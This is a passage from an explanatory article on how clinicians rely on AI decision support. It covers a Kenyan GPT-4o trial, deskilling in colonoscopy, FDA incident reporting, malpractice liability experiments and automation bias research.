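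Public accounts of the trial tend to give one figure or the other. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. A reader of only one account could misjudge which way the result leaned.

The officers' notes improved more clearly than their patients' results. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had the tool. Yet the trial found no significant difference in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real change. The tool may also have changed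 what officers wrote more than what they did. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, offers another reason in the University of Birmingham's account, which is that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged whether GPT-4o's advice was safe, whether the officer had followed it, and whether the officer's response was justified. The table uses counts from a flow diagram in the paper that links these judgements. "Safe" covers advice rated either definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

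| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel found 716 of the officers' responses unjustified. In 701 of these, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all, and nearly all of that advice was safe. In the other 15, the officer followed the advice fully, and these are probably the 6 neutral and 9 unsafe alerts in that column.

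Officers followed unsafe advice at least partly in 25 of 42 cases (60%), almost the same share as in the safety review. They may have accepted as few as 9 errors, because an officer who partly followed an alert could have taken only the harmless part. Officers also rejected 206 safe alerts outright.

Officers showed some ability to tell unsafe alerts from safe ones. They rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts and 22% of the safe ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. This contradicts the safety review's conclusion that officers were more willing to act on harmful advice. Different ways of counting may explain the contradiction. A red alert always reports a problem with what the officer has written, so following it requires a change, whether the advice is good or bad. An officer who did nothing could not appear to have accepted it.

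Some of the ignored advice may not have been worth following. An alert can be safe and appropriate yet make little difference to the patient, and Njeri told NPR that she finds about half the recommendations helpful, though they are seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour. One clinician in the study by Korom and colleagues complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The panel judged from the record, so it may not have known all of an officer's reasons. But it seems unlikely that good reasons explain most of the 701 cases.

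In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many problems marked red as those without it. To get them to follow more alerts, Penda began coaching them and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues on the share of visits they "left in red". Their share fell to about 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors also grew from 4.3% before the coaching to 12.7% after it started, although Penda had improved the software in the meantime.

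The measure gives clinicians a worse score when they correctly reject an unsafe alert. They can also turn a red signal yellow or green by adding words to the notes. Penalizing some correct rejections seems acceptable when the advice is this good. If the officers in the trial had fully followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have fully followed 738 more safe ones and 33 more unsafe ones. That would do more good than harm unless following an unsafe alert did, on average, over 22 times as much harm as following a safe one did good. The balance would be worse for a less accurate tool, or for a type of patient on whom GPT-4o often makes mistakes. Penda could keep the coaching and reduce the risk by having a physician review a sample of rejected alerts and not counting justified rejections against clinicians.

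### How many patients it would take to find rare harm

Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it went to hospital or died within 14 days. An independent review attributed none of the trial's serious events to AI Consult. The adjusted odds ratio for these outcomes was again 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut the odds by more than two thirds or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues note that finding no difference does not show that the two groups were equally safe.

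A standard formula shows why a larger trial would have to be so much larger. Write *p*₁ for the rate of serious events without the tool and *p*₂ for the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients. The table applies the formula to a rate of 4 serious events per 1,000 patients without the tool, close to the rate in the trial.

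| Serious events with the tool | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 8 per 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 6 per 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 per 1,000 | 140,000 |
| 4.5 per 1,000 | 530,000 |

The trial analysed 9,347 patients, too few to reliably detect even a doubling. A trial would need more patients than the table suggests, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The trial's planners allowed for this by enrolling 50% more patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in serious events, and Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR it would take about 139,000. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

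Harm from accepted wrong advice could be even harder to detect. In the safety review, harmful advice reached the final record in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations. If one in 100 of those patients went to hospital or died as a result, there would be about 0.5 extra serious events per 1,000 patients (the last row of the table). If officers at Penda used such a tool at all 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 180 people a year. Even a trial of 530,000 patients might not detect this harm, because serious events that the tool prevented would offset it in the average.

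Measuring how often wrong advice causes a wrong decision would take far fewer patients. In shadow mode, GPT-4o's advice is recorded but hidden from the clinician. Reviewers could identify the unsafe alerts in both groups and compare what clinicians did with and without seeing them. This would separate the mistakes that GPT-4o caused from those that clinicians would have made anyway. If 4.2% of red alerts are unsafe, as in the trial, reviewing 4,000 from each group would yield about 170 unsafe alerts per group, enough to detect a difference in error rates of around 15 percentage points.

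## What clinicians learn or lose with continued use

Most experiments so far have lasted an hour or two, and the Kenyan trial enrolled patients for only a few months. Clinicians may use the same tool for years and could learn from their patients' outcomes where it goes wrong, which would make its errors less dangerous. But they could also lose the skill they need to notice those errors.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

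*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested learning from outcomes in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Participants imagined treating a fictitious disease with a new drug. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 patients into 30 who would respond well and 30 who would respond poorly. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

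In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| Drug and AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
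|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "responds well" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "responds poorly" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "responds well" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "responds poorly" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. When the drug worked, this would have harmed patients. The average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 supposed poor responders than of the other patients, so about five patients who would have recovered with treatment did not.

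### Why the outcomes did not expose the error

*When Success Is Not Enough* explains that to judge a treatment, a physician has to compare how often patients recover with it and without it. Following the AI's labels makes that comparison harder. The next table uses average treatment rates to estimate what a typical physician saw in the experiment with the useless drug.

| AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
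|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds well | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Responds poorly | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |
| All patients | 34 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

The physician treated twice as many of the supposed good responders as of the others. A physician who mainly remembers successes will recall 16 recoveries after treatment among the supposed good responders and 8 among the others, and the labels will seem correct. The best evidence that the drug did nothing for the supposed good responders is that five of the seven left untreated recovered, but a physician could easily dismiss so few cases as luck. A physician who treated all 30 supposed good responders would have had no untreated patients among them to compare.

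But selective treatment can't fully explain the mistake. Across both groups, the typical physician saw about 70% of patients recover with or without the drug, which is hard to reconcile with a high rating. The ratings for supposed good responders were almost the same whether the drug worked or not, and both were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may therefore have rated how often treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones. If some thought "effective" meant this, the ratings exaggerate how badly they were misled.

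The wrong labels were harder to detect than the useless drug. A physician would have had to compare recoveries among treated patients in the two groups, which were 16 of 23 in one and 8 of 11 in the other. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, reliably detecting a difference between recovery rates of 70% and 50% takes about 90 treated patients in each group. One physician with 34 treated patients could not rule out a difference of that size, so it was reasonable to keep some trust in the labels. A hospital could find the error by pooling many physicians' results, but only if the physicians sometimes went against the AI's advice.

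The experiments had no group that worked without the AI's labels, so they cannot show how much better physicians would have learned without the AI. Describing the advice as AI-based may not have mattered much. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public without describing it that way, and physicians in the first experiment who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow it significantly more. An older study, *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, used a similar task to show how a prior belief in a drug leads people to give it more often and then overrate it.

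Real physicians would also know something about the disease and could check the AI's label against the patient's history and tests. But they rarely learn the outcome so quickly. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI did not mark may hear about it years later or never. Even immediate feedback may not be enough, since it did not make participants noticeably more careful in the pilot that enrolled mostly nurses.

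Teaching people how to judge evidence may help a little. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* found that such teaching partly reduced the illusion of causality, but *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that a hint about how patients came to receive a drug did not reduce it. A hospital could also show physicians the recovery rates of both treated and untreated patients. But in clinics these groups usually differ in how sick they are, so the comparison could mislead physicians in a new way unless the hospital adjusted for that difference.

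### Polish colonoscopies without AI

If outcomes rarely expose an AI's errors, clinicians have to rely on their own skill to notice them. Researchers call the loss of such skill deskilling, and *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the lining of the large bowel. The doctor looks especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates go with better protection against cancer.

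Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, doctors working without it missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than they had before.

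These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who has come to wait for a mark on the screen might search less actively, and that habit could be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

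### What else changed in those months

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to treat patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) concludes that differences between the two groups of patients probably still affect the comparison.

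Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they found before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the tool helped at all in Poland, something else lowered detection even when the AI was on. Doctors may have searched less attentively, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have had the same effect. The fall from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

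Five doctors, all women, accounted for most of the decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been only about 2 points. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average on their own.

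The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, with 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. This suggests that they mostly missed less dangerous growths, but the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior", according to an article on The Hospitalist's website. Later, in a reply to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they and a colleague more cautiously described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

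### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies, 3,274 of them in the two phases without AI. It counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth that they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

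| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All 13 doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The experienced doctors performed about the same throughout, with no noticeable benefit from the AI even when it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who paid little attention to the tool would have had little chance to become dependent on it, so the result is weaker evidence about doctors who do rely on AI.

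The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. But these doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

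### How far the two studies disagree

The fairest comparison is between the Polish doctors and the six experienced Norwegians. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors working without AI were less likely to find a growth after they had used AI than before.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Timing of the second measurement | While doctors used AI on other days | After removal of the AI |
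| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one growth of 5 mm or more |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Norwegian interval is compatible with either a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall, or a rise to about 31%. If AI had the same effect in both countries, the odds ratios would still differ by at least this much by chance about 7% of the time. Only the Polish study found a clear decline, but the two results don't clearly contradict each other.

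The different measures could also explain part of the gap. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a count of growths of at least 5 mm would have excluded many of them. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing instead. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, yet their detection rate without it did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. But skills could have improved for other reasons over three years, and this study, like the Polish and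 Norwegian ones, had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

Sánchez calls the Polish result an early signal, which still seems right. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large and lasting loss less likely, at least for the kinds of doctors studied. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or a temporary lapse in attention when a doctor who normally uses AI has to work without it.

Detection rates may also miss what matters most to patients. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16), in groups of equal size. They suggest that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team argues that the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured, since the cancers averaged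 about 2 cm across. This explanation is more plausible, because a growth of that size is hard to overlook. Both sides accept that nobody yet knows whether using AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer.

### Keeping the skill to notice an error

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether losing such a skill matters, since older technologies have made other medical skills obsolete. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answers in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can change as the world does. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas without AI would presumably be less likely to notice one that the AI has missed.

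None of the three colonoscopy studies measured that directly. They counted what doctors found with the AI off, when the doctors knew that no mark would appear. The same doctors might search less carefully with the AI on, as Taib's mammogram readers may have done. Researchers could test this by showing doctors recorded colonoscopies in which the AI fails to mark an adenoma, before they start using the tool and again after several months of use. A comparison group that had not used AI would show how much of any change came from seeing the recordings twice.

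Researchers could also test unaided skill better by randomly choosing which doctors receive the AI first, then comparing both groups' unaided procedures during the same months. A change like Poland's suspended screening programme would then affect both groups. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 procedures in each group, and somewhat more to allow for differences between doctors. A trial designed to detect rare injuries would need many times more.

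Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. They argue that doctors who rely on AI for detection may simply be shifting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel lining, which is safe as long as they can still work without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling.

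When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they could miss growths they would have found with it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. Some trainees may not need to practise without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, though the study had only six doctors. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulated or recorded procedures, which would let doctors practise without depriving a patient of the AI's help.

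## Who is held responsible: incident reports, courts and rules

Clinicians who become worse at noticing an AI tool's errors are still responsible for the diagnoses they sign. Harm from a medical device usually becomes public through incident reports and lawsuits, but so far these have revealed little about wrong AI advice.

### What reaches the FDA

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The rules cover users' mistakes as well as device faults. If a radiologist trusted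 the software and missed a cancer, and the delay seriously injured the patient, a manufacturer that learned of it would have to report it.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. In 93% of them, the problem was with the device, usually because of the data going into it. The other 7%, about 19 reports, involved problems with how people used the device, and were about four times as likely to involve harm as the device problems (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

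That ratio depends on which problems get reported, so it does not show that misuse is four times as dangerous as malfunction. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but when a doctor trusts a wrong result and then corrects the mistake, nobody has a reason to file a report. Problems with use may therefore enter the database mainly when they injure someone. The category also covers any kind of misuse, so the 19 reports cannot be used to estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

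Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, sees that the AI has rated the image normal, and signs a report that the lungs are clear. A year later, the patient has lung cancer. The record shows a missed diagnosis under the radiologist's name. The software did not malfunction in any obvious way, since every such tool misses some cancers. The radiologist may not remember the shadow, or may believe the AI made no difference.

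To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need the AI's output and the opinion the radiologist held before seeing it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Even these records show only that the radiologist and the AI agreed, not that the AI caused the mistake, because clinicians often make the same mistake without its help. A systematic review of records can find far more than voluntary reports, as the safety review in Kenya did when it found harmful advice that officers had adopted.

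The FDA also monitors only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient may be using a product outside that definition.

### Few lawsuits so far

Lawsuits could reveal more, because a patient's lawyer can demand records and question the doctor under oath. But Richard Anderson, head of the large US malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

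A lack of lawsuits over AI diagnoses is weak evidence that harm is rare. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four. Most malpractice cases also end in a private settlement. And a patient who does not know that an AI tool influenced the diagnosis will sue over the missed disease without mentioning AI.

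One suit that reached a state supreme court concerned a death in Alabama and a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case illustrates how a contract can allocate blame, but it does not establish that a doctor relied on a wrong result.

### The standard of care in four situations

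A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough to win a malpractice case. The patient must generally show that the doctor owed them care, that the care fell below the legal standard, and that this caused an injury. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists similar requirements in Europe: harm, fault and a clear causal link between the radiologist's conduct and the harm.

The standard of care is traditionally based on custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some US jurisdictions instead base it on what a reasonable physician would have done (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Under either test, expert witnesses usually testify, often for opposing sides. The table shows how the standard applies to a diagnosis made with AI.

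| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | The diagnosis is correct, so there is normally no claim | The patient may be injured and can point to the AI's correct answer |
| AI wrong | The patient may be injured, and the question is whether a competent clinician would have accepted the advice | The diagnosis is correct, so there is normally no claim |

In the earlier example of the man with a torn aorta, the AI diagnosed a heart attack without accounting for his unequal blood pressures. A doctor who accepted that diagnosis could not simply blame the software, because the blood pressures were in the record and a competent doctor should have acted on them. Kenneth Rashbaum, a lawyer who defends doctors, told The Hospitalist that a clinician who accepts a suggestion without considering whether it suits the patient may bear some responsibility. Even before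 AI, clinicians were commonly accused of ignoring other available information.

Now suppose that the AI had suggested a torn aorta and the doctor had dismissed it. The legal question would still be whether a competent doctor would have ordered a scan, but the patient's lawyer could also show the jury a correct warning that the doctor had read and ignored. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI mark points out the abnormality before the injury, which makes the radiologist's decision to dismiss it look even worse.

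The other two situations rarely reach a court. A doctor who correctly rejects wrong advice protects the patient but gets no legal credit for it, so few of the cases that shape the law involve a doctor who was right to override the AI.

In an influential 2019 JAMA analysis, Nicholson Price and colleagues considered eight scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that current law would hold physicians liable only for departing from the standard of care. Physicians would therefore risk liability by following an AI's unusual recommendation, but not by ignoring it and giving standard treatment. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before punishing doctors for rejecting its advice.

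The standard of care gives clearer guidance on treatment than on diagnosis. A chemotherapy drug has a usual dose, but no guideline can settle whether a particular shadow is a tumour. A radiologist following the standard of care still has to decide whether the AI is right. Jurors may also judge doctors differently from what legal theory suggests.

### What mock jurors decided

Tobia and colleagues tested the JAMA analysis on a nationally representative sample of US adults. They had 1,356 participants after excluding people who failed comprehension checks and a few others. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI recommended a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, either the usual 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg every three weeks. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1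 to 7.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on an AI's advice than to reject that advice and give the usual dose. The difference was small, but the analysis in JAMA would predict the opposite. In all four versions the dose given turned out badly, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Some participants may have faulted the doctor for rejecting advice they knew in hindsight was correct, and real jurors would have the same hindsight.

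In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to decide whether each radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. One condition mentioned no AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table combines results for the brain bleed from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

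| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Rejecting a correct AI warning raised the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI (50% versus 56%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

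Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning about its mistakes gives them more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. This would explain the leniency Bettelheim reports toward radiologists who had rejected a correct warning. It does not explain why participants were also more lenient toward radiologists who had agreed with the AI. Participants judging those radiologists learned how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. If the rate sounded low, they may have decided that trusting such a result was reasonable.

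The 2026 Axios report also describes a second experiment by Bernstein's group, which used the same brain bleed. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after seeing it.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

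The second reading brought the result close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment. But the two versions differed in both the number and order of readings, so participants may have given the radiologist credit for effort, for forming an independent opinion, or both. Nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

These experiments show how people react to a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of AI. The results may still matter outside the courtroom, because lawyers negotiating a settlement consider what a jury would probably do.

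### Does liability push doctors to follow the AI?

*Explainability matters* (2025) argues that following the machine's recommendation appears safer from a purely legal perspective. In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) describes a paper by Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that supports doctors facing claims. According to that paper, a doctor could face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice, but could also become a "liability sink" for following bad advice.

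Fear of lawsuits should push radiologists to act on any suspicion, whether it is theirs or the AI's. If the AI flags a scan that the radiologist considers normal, ordering another test is legally safer than ignoring the flag, because patients seldom sue over an unnecessary test. Another test is also safer if the radiologist suspects a bleed and the AI does not flag one. Half the mock jurors blamed the radiologist when both had missed the bleed. Acting on every suspicion would lead to more false alarms, but the fear of lawsuits should also make radiologists less willing to accept an AI's false reassurance, which was the more dangerous error in Taib's mammography study.

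Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right when the radiologist disagrees. In an invented example, an AI flags 1,000 scans that radiologists consider normal, and all 1,000 patients have a further test.

| Flags that are right | Bleeds found | Unnecessary tests | Unnecessary tests per bleed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 4 |
| 2% | 20 | 980 | 49 |

Most people would probably want the test in the first case. Testing in the second case is much harder to justify, especially if it delays urgent treatment. But a juror who hears only that the AI correctly flagged one patient's bleed can't tell the two tools apart. Giving jurors the error rate would help them do so, and would make the legal pressure better match the flag's medical value.

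Bernstein's group also tested whether radiologists decide differently when they expect the AI's result to be kept on file. In Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied results that appeared to come from AI, including four cancers wrongly called normal and eight healthy cases wrongly called abnormal. They told radiologists in two of these sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in the third that it would not.

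| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | False alarms when the AI raised one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

False alarms and missed cancers were both more common when the AI's result would stay in the file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when there is a record of it. The evidence is weak, because the analysis included only five radiologists. The differences amount to about two readings out of 40 for false alarms and one out of 20 for missed cancers, which could easily be chance. The wrong advice had a much larger effect than the record. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, so a permanent record might matter more in a hospital.

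Missed cancers also increased, whereas they should have fallen if fear of lawsuits made radiologists act on every suspicion. Radiologists may worry more about visibly contradicting the AI than about which mistake is more likely to lead to a claim.

Liability may also make doctors check more carefully, though it gives them no extra time to do so. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), physicians said that their own clinical judgement was still the best way to protect patients and reduce legal risk. But they worried that they and their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital.

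The mock-juror results give hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein told AJMC that this takes longer and that each practice must weigh the time against the legal risk. The precaution could reduce a hospital's legal risk without reducing its diagnostic errors, because the experiments on the order of advice, described earlier, did not establish that judging first makes clinicians better at rejecting wrong answers.

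### Accountability on a simulated flight

Psychologists tested whether accountability reduces automation bias long before today's medical AI. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students on simulated flights kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had a computer aid that signalled when to act. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

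Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still performed better overall than students without the aid, much as in many of the medical studies.

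In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not. The experiment is good evidence that incentives can reduce automation bias, at least among students who have the correct information in front of them. The students could catch a wrong instruction by looking at a gauge, but a doctor may have no equally reliable way to check an AI's diagnosis.

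Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. In *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Professional pilots already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so a researcher's instructions may add little, and the same is probably true of doctors.

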